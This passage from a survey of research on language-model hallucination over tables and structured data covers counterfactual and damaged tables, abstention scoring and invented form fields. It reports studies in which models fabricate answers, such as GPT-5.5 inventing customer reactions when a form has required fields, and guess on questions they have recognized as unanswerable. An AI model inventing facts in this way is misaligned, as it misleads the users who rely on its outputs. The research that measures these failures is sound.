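The question counts are also small. GPT-5.4-Mini's 18.92 points are 14 questions out of 74, which is probably too many to be chance. Gemini's drop on the same level is only four questions. Even if those were the only four results that changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

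### What the counterfactual gap measures

A model can score lower on a counterfactual table than on the original because it misreads tables or because it overrides what it reads with memorized facts. Both causes can produce the same gap. Suppose model A reads the table correctly for 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40 it fails to find the answer and guesses from memory, which gives the true fact in 20 cases. It scores 80% on the original table and 60% on the counterfactual one. Model B reads the table correctly for 80 questions, but in 20 of them it answers from memory whenever its memory conflicts with the table. It also scores 80% and 60%.

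Running a closed-book test and checking whether the wrong answers match the original values would both help to separate these cases. Wang and Liu list both as future work. They did read the explanations behind changed answers and found that many appealed to real-world facts, but they give no count.

The choice of models limits the conclusion further. Both commercial models are cheaper versions of larger ones, and the biggest open model has 9 billion parameters. Larger models in the Qwen and Gemma families answered more counterfactual questions correctly, but their gaps did not shrink as reliably. On temporal reasoning, the gap was 10.81 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 8.10 points for the 2-billion-parameter model in the same family. ContraTable shows that small models from 2026 still have the problem, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the strongest models have it.

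The prompt may also have made the gap larger. It specified an answer followed by a brief explanation, with no instruction to reason step by step. A model that starts its answer before following the links between tables has to guess part of it, and those guesses could easily come from memory. With the US presidents, reasoning before answering removed nearly all errors of this kind. It might do the same here, although an earlier study with medal tables gives mixed evidence.

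One older model, GPT-4o, graded every response. It considered the explanation as well as the answer, so a correct "yes" with faulty reasoning could count as wrong. It might also reject a reply that correctly repeats a false capital because the reply contradicts the real one, which would inflate the gap. This error can't be common on simple questions, because GPT-4o accepted every counterfactual lookup answer from GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini, but it could matter more when explanations involve several facts. Wang and Liu checked samples by hand and revised the grading instructions several times, but do not report how often GPT-4o agreed with people.

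### Medal tables and database queries

*LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compares direct and program-based answering on counterfactual data. Its dataset, TempTabQA-C, uses Wikipedia's fact boxes about athletes and their medals. A program fills in question templates, such as how old an athlete was when they won their latest Olympic silver medal, and a database query computes the answer. The test set has 578 questions about the original data and 699 about altered versions.

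The scores below are exact-match percentages, with the original data first. "Chain of thought" means prompting the model to write out intermediate steps. "Chosen examples" are sample questions and queries that resemble the question at hand.

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, fixed examples | 56.57 → 42.35 | 52.91 → 39.92 |
| Direct answering, chain of thought | 69.90 → 48.50 | 66.46 → 55.75 |
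| Python program, table visible | 56.40 → 47.07 | 53.83 → 46.20 |
| SQL query, fixed examples | 65.22 → 60.94 | 59.08 → 55.52 |
| SQL query, chosen examples | 71.63 → 68.67 | 65.29 → 65.13 |

Chain of thought did not reliably close the gap between accuracy on the original data and on the counterfactual data. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points on the original data but by only 6 on the counterfactual data, which widened the gap from 14 to 21 points. Gemini's gap narrowed slightly. Newer models have long superseded both, so these scores are now of historical interest.

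With SQL and chosen examples, GPT-4o's gap was only 3 points. The reason is that the model never saw the medals. It received a schema, meaning the names of the tables and columns and the links between them, and had to write a query. Asked how many gold medals Michael Phelps won in 2008, it would write something like this (simplified here to a single table):

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM medals WHERE athlete = 'Michael Phelps' AND type = 'Gold' AND year = 2008`

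The model may well have memorized that Phelps won eight medals, but the query doesn't use that number. The computer counts the rows in the altered database and returns five if there are only five.

The Python programs show more clearly why hiding the data matters. There the model sees the table and copies the relevant values into its program before calculating. It can miscopy a value or substitute a remembered one, and GPT-4o's gap with this method was about 9 points. Kulkarni and colleagues slightly overstate the benefit of showing only a schema when they claim it leaves no room for memorization. A model asked how old Phelps was when he won a medal could still write 1985 into the query as his year of birth instead of looking it up, but anyone who read the query could see that.

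The original and counterfactual questions are not matched pairs, so one set may be harder. If the counterfactual questions were much harder to understand, the SQL scores should also have fallen, but they hardly did. A difference in table size is more difficult to rule out. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 74.15 on small tables and 56.13 on large ones, while scores for SQL with chosen examples were almost unaffected by size. If the counterfactual set contained more large tables, that alone would lower the direct scores and leave the SQL scores almost unchanged.

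Many errors were unrelated to memory. In one example from the paper, the model correctly counted one gold and three bronze medals for the swimmer Emma Weyant, then answered "no" when asked whether she had more bronze than gold. Using SQL introduced other errors. Some queries returned one result when the question required a list, and others used columns that did not exist. Even with the best method, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were wrong.

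### The same facts in another order

A remembered answer stays correct when a table is shuffled, so shuffling tests something other than memory. On StructFact, shuffling rows and columns together lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by several points. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, found larger losses on much smaller tables, which averaged about 10 rows and 5 columns. They first removed questions that depend on order, such as those about the last row. On WikiTableQuestions, a random shuffle lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.47 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.26 when the researchers searched for the worst order using the model's gradients (a measure of how each change affects the answer).

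Reversing the columns did more harm than reversing the rows. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because reordering columns changes the word order within every row, whereas moving a row leaves its contents intact.

Their main results cover only small, older open models, which score low even on the original tables. By comparison, three models from 2024 averaged 75% on the same benchmark in the TableRoute study. A model that does poorly on the original table may be unusually sensitive to changes in it.

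Row order also affects whether newer models find mistakes in a table. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked three models to list every row with an error that could affect the answer. They then moved those rows from the top of the table to the bottom without changing any cell. The share of trials in which the model found all of these rows rose from 43.9% to 60.6% for GPT-5 Mini, from 61.1% to 72.8% for Qwen Plus and from 47.8% to 59.4% for MiniMax-M2.5. All three models found every faulty row less often when those rows were further apart.

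Finding the errors was a smaller part of the problem than deciding what to do about them. For 154 questions, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the faulty table, a version with every relevant error marked, or a version that human reviewers had repaired. The marked version came with an instruction to correct each marked value if the table supported a correction and otherwise to exclude the row. Marking the errors made little difference to accuracy. When the models could run code, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher with the repaired tables than with the marked ones, because the reviewers had already decided how to handle each error.

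### Damaged tables

Real tables often arrive damaged because someone has scanned them, copied them from a PDF or typed them in by hand. Here is the bridge record after the last column has slipped down by one row:

```
| Bridge | Town    | Opened | Length (m) |
|--------|---------|--------|------------|
| Alder  | Norwick | 1931   |            |
| Birch  | Norwick | 1958   | 420        |
| Cedar  | Eastham | 1974   | 610        |
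| Dove   | Eastham | 1999   |            |
|        |         |        | 350        |
```

Someone who sees 350 in a row of its own will probably suspect that the column has slipped down and move it back up, but a model that reads the table as it stands will say that Birch is 420 metres long instead of 610.

Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested whether models make such repairs. They damaged tables from WikiTableQuestions in nine ways. Four affected cell contents: lookalike characters (S7 for 57), stray symbols, swapped decimal and thousands separators, and labels that do not fit their values. The other five affected the layout: columns shifted vertically, rows shifted horizontally, merged entries, split entries, and footnote marks inside cells.

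A program produced 3,891 damaged versions. Claude Opus 4.5 and then five human reviewers discarded those a reader could not repair and those whose damage did not affect how to work out the answer. The remaining 506 keep their original answers. The reviewers agreed on 83% of a sample, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.11 because they accepted most items and would often have agreed by chance. An agreement measure designed for such lopsided choices gave 0.79.

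The researchers tested each model with and without a one-sentence warning in the instructions, which told the model to correct inconsistencies such as shifted rows or columns before its analysis. The scores below are from tests in which the models received the table as text and could run Python code.

| Model | Undamaged | Damaged, no warning | Damaged, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.99% | 65.02% | 74.11% |
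| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.55% | 78.85% | 84.46% |

Dutta and colleagues stress that models tend to treat tables as well formed, and quote an accuracy of only 68% for the two models. That figure seems to be an average over five set-ups, including images and trials without code. With text and code, Opus repaired most of the damage without being told to look for it. The warning then recovered about half of GPT-5.4's loss and nearly two-thirds of Opus's. Without code it helped less, adding 3 to 4 points for each model.

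A one-sentence warning is easy to add, but it might lead a model to "repair" undamaged tables. The paper reports no scores for undamaged tables with the warning, so how often this happens is unknown.

Some kinds of damage were much harder than others. With the warning, Opus correctly answered all questions about tables with horizontally shifted rows and 91% of those about tables with lookalike characters, but only 57% of those about tables with vertically shifted columns. GPT-5.4 answered 36% of the vertical-shift questions correctly with or without the warning, even though the warning mentions shifted columns. Opus got 70% of them right when it had to open the file with code instead of receiving a printed copy. A vertically shifted column can be harder to spot than a misread character, which is visible within one cell, because the column can look normal in every row except the first and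 last.

Because WikiTableQuestions is public, a model could ignore the damaged table and recall the answer. The researchers searched the models' code for answers typed in from memory and found none. For one model that worked without code, they examined all 278 correct answers and found that the model had repaired the data each time.

### When it is sensible to prefer memory

If a table gives Lyon as the capital of France, ContraTable counts the answer "Paris" as a hallucination. This arguably penalizes a model for sensibly preferring a true fact to a false table.

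The pattern of the scores counts against this reading. If models were rejecting false facts on principle, they should do so most often in lookups, where the false fact is easy to see. But GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini answered every counterfactual lookup question from the table. The models reverted to the true facts only when they had to combine several tables, which looks more like a mistake than a deliberate rejection. The prompt also included an instruction to use only the tables.

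Models can follow such an instruction very well when it concerns only one fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a sentence with a false fact, such as the wrong director for a film. When told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, their rate of false answers ranged from 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3). After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the document's version for 95% of obscure facts but only 72% of well-known ones.

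When a table conflicts with a model's memory, which one the model should follow depends mainly on what the user wants. It should follow the table when the table holds private records, a hypothetical budget or news more recent than the model's training. Footballers change clubs every summer, so a model that "corrects" a transfer table from memory will often introduce an error. The model should give its memory more weight when the user is asking about the world and has supplied the table only as a possible source.

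Repairing damage also requires background knowledge. In one of Dutta and colleagues' examples, a patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) is lower than the diastolic. Only someone who knows what the terms mean would notice this conflict, but it is within the table itself. ContraTable's false copy has no such conflicts, so the only sign of error is that the table differs from what the model has memorized.

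Even then, the model could give the table's answer and mention the discrepancy, which would help the user under either reading. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often models mention such conflicts, using documents rather than tables. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, texts that contradicted facts the models had reliably gotten right beforehand. Only about a third of the multiple-choice responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which chat programs often hide, than in their replies.

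In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document, the models nearly always flagged the most implausible claims but flagged roughly 25% of the most plausible ones. Luo and colleagues point out that users are least likely to catch these plausible errors on their own.

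## Questions the data cannot answer

Some questions cannot be answered from the data. For example, if a table of bridges leaves Cedar's length blank, it doesn't show which bridge is the longest. Researchers call declining to answer "abstention", and much of their recent work is on why models so often guess instead.

### What a guess is worth

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the usual way of scoring tests for hallucinations. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Suppose a scan of the bridge record is smudged, and a model assigns a 60% probability to Birch having opened in 1958. Answering "1958" earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing would score higher on average than abstaining even at a probability of 1%, because a wrong answer loses no points.

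A penalty for errors changes this. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guess of 1958 now has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

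Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, shows how many errors this scoring can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of short closed-book questions, the older model o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. The last column below applies the 3-point penalty to the published rates.

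| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |

A program that declined every question would score 0 and beat both models. Neither model was given this rule, so the last column shows only how much the ranking depends on the scoring.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute. The claim that models guess because developers train and select them for high scores on such tests is plausible but much harder to verify.

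Tests on structured data partly avoid the problem, because "not enough information" can be the reference answer and earn the point. But a model still maximizes its accuracy by choosing that answer only when it seems more likely than any other. This will rarely happen in a test like StructFact, where fewer than 3% of the questions are undecidable.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, so that a model can use it to choose between answering and abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow such a rule. The main experiment used twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and closed-book trivia questions, not tables. An abstention earned t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering again raised the expected score only when the chance of being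 right was above the threshold t.

The table shows how often the models abstained, averaged over the twelve versions. In the second row, the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain".

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

If a model followed the rule, its abstention rate would rise or stay the same as t increased, but these models abstained slightly less often. The extra line had a large effect even though it doesn't mention the penalty, and a sentence that permitted abstention without stating a threshold raised the rate to 55%. A high rate of "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that a model bases its decision to answer on how likely it is to be correct.

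The near-constant 92% could still be consistent if the models gave almost every answer less than an even chance of being right. That would be far too pessimistic, because they got 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. Moon also asked the models whether their own answers were correct, converted the replies into calibrated probabilities, and used ordinary software to apply the threshold. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models answered only 7% when they made the decision themselves with the extra line. But the conversion used the known answers to the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated the method on one trivia collection and applied it to another, it sometimes scored worse than never answering.

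Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

### Forms with no room for "unknown"

Letting a model abstain matters even more when it has to fill in a form, as it does in a lot of business software. For example, a program that processes customer complaints may require a JSON reply with a field for the customer's mood, which the model must choose from a fixed list.

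Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, kept the record and the question the same and changed only the form of the reply. Each of 40 invented social media posts came with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The question was how people had reacted, which the counts can't show. Thirteen models answered in three formats:

- **Free text:** two to four sentences of prose.
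- **Form with a way out:** every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or an empty value.
- **Form with required fields:** the model must choose a sentiment from a list, name several themes and give a representative reaction.

The table shows how often the models invented a reaction.

| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
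| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented information in one of 40 free-text answers, but in all 40 forms with required fields. In the forms it reported, for example, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. It had recognized that the replies were missing when it could answer in prose, so a failure to read the record is very unlikely to be the cause.

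The 100% is partly a result of the design. When a form has required fields and no "unknown" option, a model that doesn't know the answer can't fill it in honestly, so this column measures whether a model will break the format. Haiku broke it every time, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the form, and Opus broke it in 39 of 53 trials.

Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination is clearly right for GPT-5.5, but most of the open models, and Sonnet, were already inventing reactions in free text, and Haiku invented fewer with the strict form. Only one of the thirteen models changed dramatically. The formats were also graded differently, since a model judged the prose and a simple program checked the forms, although a second judge agreed with the first in 93% of cases.

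Allowing models to leave a field empty completely restored GPT-5.5's honesty. Opus also used the option nearly every time, but it made little difference to the others. In a further test, software restricted five of the open models to text that fitted the form, with "insufficient evidence" or an empty value among the permitted choices. In about 200 trials, the models never used these for the sentiment, themes or reaction. They used "insufficient evidence" 12 times for how controversial the post was, a less important field.

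In an earlier version of the task that used prose, a direct instruction not to infer sentiment cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0%, but only because it left every field empty. Each model had only ten trials, but the results are a good reason to test a warning with the actual form and not just in a chat window.

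A second set of 20 records shows which fields lead models to invent answers. The records were support tickets that listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had no transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 required forms, usually by guessing from the other details. It invented complaints in 3. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and it could write "no quote available". The three Claude models invented nothing in any format, even though Sonnet had made up reactions to most of the posts. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals.

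Refusing can also cause problems, because a program that expects JSON may crash when it receives an explanation in prose. On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason, which software can at least detect. More simply, the designer of the form can add "unknown" to every list of choices and then check that the chosen model uses it.

### Claims outside the database

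PhantomFill removes the evidence from a short record, where the gap is easy to see. In ClaimDB, a model has to search a large database before it can conclude that the evidence isn't there. The database about schools in California provides examples of the three kinds of undecidable claim:

- **Outside the database:** most families in the town of Hyampom choose homeschooling. The database has no information about homeschooling.
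- **Hypothetical:** a new campus in Pinecrest would have lifted the town out of the five lowest enrollments.
- **Subjective:** Emigrant Gap provides the most nurturing environment for learning.

These claims all test whether a model recognizes the limits of a database. Cedar's blank cell is somewhat different, because the right column exists and one value is missing. A model can recognize the hypothetical and subjective claims from their wording alone. For the first two kinds, Theologitis and colleagues made the test harder by choosing claims close to the subject of the data, such as the claim that crimes in central Chicago disproportionately involve tourists. To reject that claim as undecidable, a model has to check whether the police database records anything about the victims.

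A third of the test claims are undecidable, so a program that always chose "not enough information" would score about 33%. This is a fairer baseline for the models' scores than the 45% for the full collection. The fourth column below shows the share of all claims given the "not enough information" label, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Undecidable claims recognized | Precision of that label | Share of all claims given that label | Overall accuracy |
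|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 96.3% | 27% | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.2% | 98.3% | 23% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 96.2% | 23% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | 83.0% | 35% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.2% | 67.6% | 43% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.0% | 45.0% | 70% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 95.2% | 37.6% | 84% | 41.6% |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly gave a verdict on 22% and 32% of the undecidable claims, respectively. The published rates imply that more than half of these verdicts were "contradicted", so the models often treated a lack of evidence as evidence that a claim was false. Theologitis and colleagues describe both models as strongly biased against the label for undecidable claims, partly because the models almost never chose it for claims that the data do settle. But the label would be wrong for those claims, so rarely choosing it there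 is not evidence of bias.

Many small models made the opposite mistake and reported a lack of evidence when the evidence was there. This also happens in work with professional workbooks. GPT-4.1-nano recognized 95% of the undecidable claims, but only because it labeled 84% of all claims undecidable. Its precision was 38%, hardly better than chance, so abstention scores need to include both recall and precision.

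GPT-4o-mini appears to have recognized only 10.7% of the undecidable claims, by far the lowest figure. This result is easy to misread because the model's published rates imply that it gave a valid label for only about 63% of claims, so many of its runs must have failed before it reached a verdict.

### When the answer is missing from a graph

The undecidable claims in ClaimDB are artificial. Systems that answer questions from large knowledge graphs can lack evidence by accident, because they first select a small part of the graph and may leave out the answer. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) recorded what happened when the selected part contained the answer and when it did not. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, had to answer each question by choosing items from the selected part, or reply "unknown". Two of the question sets, WebQSP and CWQ, are in English, and PUGG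 is in Polish.

| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer in the supplied graph | 63.0% | 39.9% | 47.7% |
| "Unknown" when the answer was absent | 39.1% | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| "Unknown" when the answer was present | 3.6% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Hallucination rate of the answers given, answer present | 38.7% | 42.4% | 42.5% |

The paper counts any chosen item that is not in the answer key as a hallucination. When the supplied graph does not contain the answer, the hallucination rate is therefore 100%, since the model could only choose items from that graph. The model chose something 45% to 61% of the time, and this is the informative figure.

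However, combining the first three rows shows that when Llama 4 Scout replied "unknown", the answer was absent in 86% to 98% of cases. On StructFact, most of GPT-4o-mini's "not sure" replies were to questions that could be answered, though undecidable questions were also much rarer there. Llama 4 Scout abstained too rarely, and it also made many mistakes when the answer was present.

KG-Guard is a small program that estimates whether each chosen item is wrong, based on the question and the graph, including the links around the item. Its F1 scores for finding wrong items were 82.0 on WebQSP, 87.4 on CWQ and 84.3 on PUGG. Flagging every item would score 65.9 on WebQSP and 83.5 on each of the other two, so KG-Guard is a big improvement on WebQSP but a much smaller one on CWQ and PUGG.

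When Sawczyn and colleagues had the model retry the flagged items, the share of exactly correct replies on CWQ rose from 51.1% to 68.8%. Only about 40% of those questions had an answer in the graph, so the scoring must either count "unknown" as correct or exclude such replies. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the model withdrawing wrong answers rather than finding right ones. Withdrawing a wrong answer still helps a user who would otherwise have received it.

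### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may guess at an unanswerable question because it fails to detect the flaw, or it may detect the flaw and guess anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found signs that reasoning models do the latter. They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems with flaws such as a missing condition or an undefined operation. Although the prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems in the main dataset.

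In some failures, the model made up the missing fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and calculated an answer. In the others, it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

To test whether the models had recognized that a problem was unanswerable, the researchers interrupted their reasoning at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could correctly abstain at one of these points. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, it could also often explain what was wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because asking for that explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable, and repeated interruptions gave the model several chances to abstain. Stronger evidence is that a simple statistical readout of the models' internal activity could tell answerable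 from unanswerable problems, mostly with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then used this readout to decide when to encourage the model to abstain. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than three percentage points. These models evidently had much of the necessary information, but it had too little effect on their final answers.

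Reasoning helped models put US presidents in order, but it seems to make them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention performance by 24% on average. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, but the balance was much less favourable to abstention in the reasoning versions.

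*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) names the problem and proposes that the model first judge whether the evidence is sufficient and, if it isn't, abstain immediately. This prevents the long further reasoning that leads a model to answer anyway, but it depends on the first judgment being right.

None of this work clearly covers tables. Liu and colleagues use maths problems, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists mathematics, science, research papers and clinical dialogue among AbstentionBench's domains, but not tables. A blank cell resembles a missing condition in a maths problem, so the same failure seems likely with tables, but no published study appears to have checked for it in a reasoning model's working. SKA-Bench comes closer, since DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered when the needed rows were missing,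 but the scores don't show whether the model had detected the gap.

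## Checking every claim in what models write

A model that answers "Birch" makes one claim, and the grader knows in advance what it will be about. Free writing is less predictable, because a model asked to describe the bridges might add, as in the earlier example, that one of them is a steel arch. A short-answer test would be unlikely to include a question about steel, so a grader would catch this invented detail only by checking each claim against the table.

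Some studies give the model a record and check the text it writes from that record. Others ask the model for a whole table or list from memory and check every cell or item.

### False details in business descriptions

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models describe 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues in 100 to 200 words each. For each venue, they gave the models up to three customer reviews and a JSON record from the review site Yelp, with fields such as parking, Wi-Fi and reservations. They told the models to use only these data and not to make anything up. Two annotators then independently marked every false or unsupported span of text.

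Of the 6,198 descriptions, 68.6% contained at least one such span, compared with 29% of answers to everyday questions and 30% of news summaries. But the average for the descriptions combines results from two very different groups of models.

| Model | Descriptions with an error | Marked spans | Share of spans due to blank fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 384 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 354 | 59% |
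| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 1,775 | 13% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 2,803 | 16% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84% | 1,834 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 2,140 | 20% |

As with counting rows, small error rates add up. If 15 independent claims are each 98% likely to be right, at least one will be wrong 26% of the time, which is about GPT-3.5's rate.

The annotators labeled each span as either a conflict, which contradicts the evidence, or baseless information, which goes beyond it. They also marked each span as evident or subtle, which gave four types.

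| Type | In the data | In the description |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Reservations: false | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | A reviewer struggled to find a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | Takeout: true | Customers can get takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

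It is hard to see why inventing exact hours counts as subtle while inventing a delivery service counts as evident. The difference between conflict and baseless information is clearer, and baseless information was much more common across the three tasks.

Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors in the descriptions to inconsistent handling of the JSON data, especially times and attributes. An attribute can be true, false or null, which marks a missing value. Models often read null as "no" and described a bar with no Wi-Fi entry as having no Wi-Fi. This is the same mistake as deciding which bridge is longest when Cedar's length is blank. Misreading null accounts for 17.7% of all marked spans and for most of GPT-4's. Without these spans, GPT-4 has 145 errors and GPT-3.5 has 315, so GPT-4 was clearly better at everything else. The prompt did not explain what null means, and adding a sentence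 to explain it might have prevented many of these errors.

Errors in times probably have a different cause. Yelp lists opening hours separately for each day, and a writer who condenses seven entries into "open daily until 10 pm" makes a false claim if the closing time on Sunday is different.

Longer records did not lead to more errors. The shortest third had 1.51 marked spans per description and the longest third had 1.49. All of these records are short, though, so this doesn't contradict the losses on long tables.

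### Newer models and fresh tables

The models in RAGTruth date from 2023, and human checking on this scale is expensive to repeat. Some later research leaves out the structured part of the dataset. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) uses the everyday questions and news summaries but not the business descriptions, because their input is unlike ordinary text.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 test by Kasner and Dušek with similar results. In that test, open models with 7 billion parameters wrote about weather, ice hockey, phones and other subjects, and 76% to 86% of their texts contained an error. Song and colleagues reduced the error rates of even smaller models by training them on texts written by a larger model. A model can also avoid errors by writing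 less, so they checked that the improved texts still covered the data.

Tests that use Wikipedia tables also risk contamination, because a model may have seen both the table and sentences about it in training. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by collecting tables from February to May 2025 that were newer than the models' training data. Six open models wrote five one-sentence statements about each table. Crowdworkers marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check in a sample of the statements from four of the models. The table gives the share marked incorrect or misleading, calculated from the published counts. Each figure is based on 250 statements.

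| Model | Older tables | New tables, same mix of topics | New tables, balanced topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 36% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 36% | 24% | 32% |

These rates are high for single sentences. GPT-4's business descriptions averaged only one marked span for every three texts. But those descriptions mostly restate fields, while many FreshTab statements involve a count, a ranking or a comparison.

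All four models made fewer errors on new tables than on old ones. This is weak evidence that memory doesn't help, because the models also wrote simpler statements about the new tables. A typical statement about an old table was that three episodes had ratings above 16%, and a typical one about a new table was that France is in qualifying group D.

Some errors came from misunderstanding what a table covers. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won more awards than any other film at a festival, based on a list of only *Bird*'s awards. Another wrote that Myanmar had the second-highest number of missing people after an earthquake, equal to the total for all affected countries. It had probably ranked the "total" row as a country.

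Onderková and colleagues also compared automatic graders with the crowdworkers. Two programs trained to judge whether a table supports a sentence hardly agreed with people (correlations of 0.11 and 0.12). A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.53, which is high enough to help compare averages over many statements but too low to settle whether a particular statement is true. The choice of grader also affected the main result, because the new tables looked harder when graded by one of the trained programs but not when graded by people.

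Examples labelled by people can make a model judge more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave o3-mini other summaries of the same article with the errors marked, and its balanced accuracy rose from at most 68.8% to 84.0%. The human labels are open to dispute, however, and *SHAM-Bench* (2026) calls for more reliable ones.

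### Turning a sentence into a program

For some statements, a computer can do the checking. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four models write up to 20 statements about each of 100 artificial tables, using words such as "all", "most", "some" and "no". These words have exact meanings. If R is the set of rows that a statement is about and S is the set of rows with the stated property, then

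most(R, S) is true if |R ∩ S| > ½ × |R|

Three of the four bridges opened after 1950, so the claim "Most of the bridges opened after 1950" is true. The claim "Most Norwick bridges opened after 1950" is false because only one of the two did, which is exactly half.

The model that wrote the statements then wrote a short Python function to test each one. It saw the column names but not the cell values, so it could not tailor the function to the answer. The functions then ran on the table. To check the method, people also judged the statements for 30 tables per model.

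| Model | True according to the program | True according to people | Program and people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
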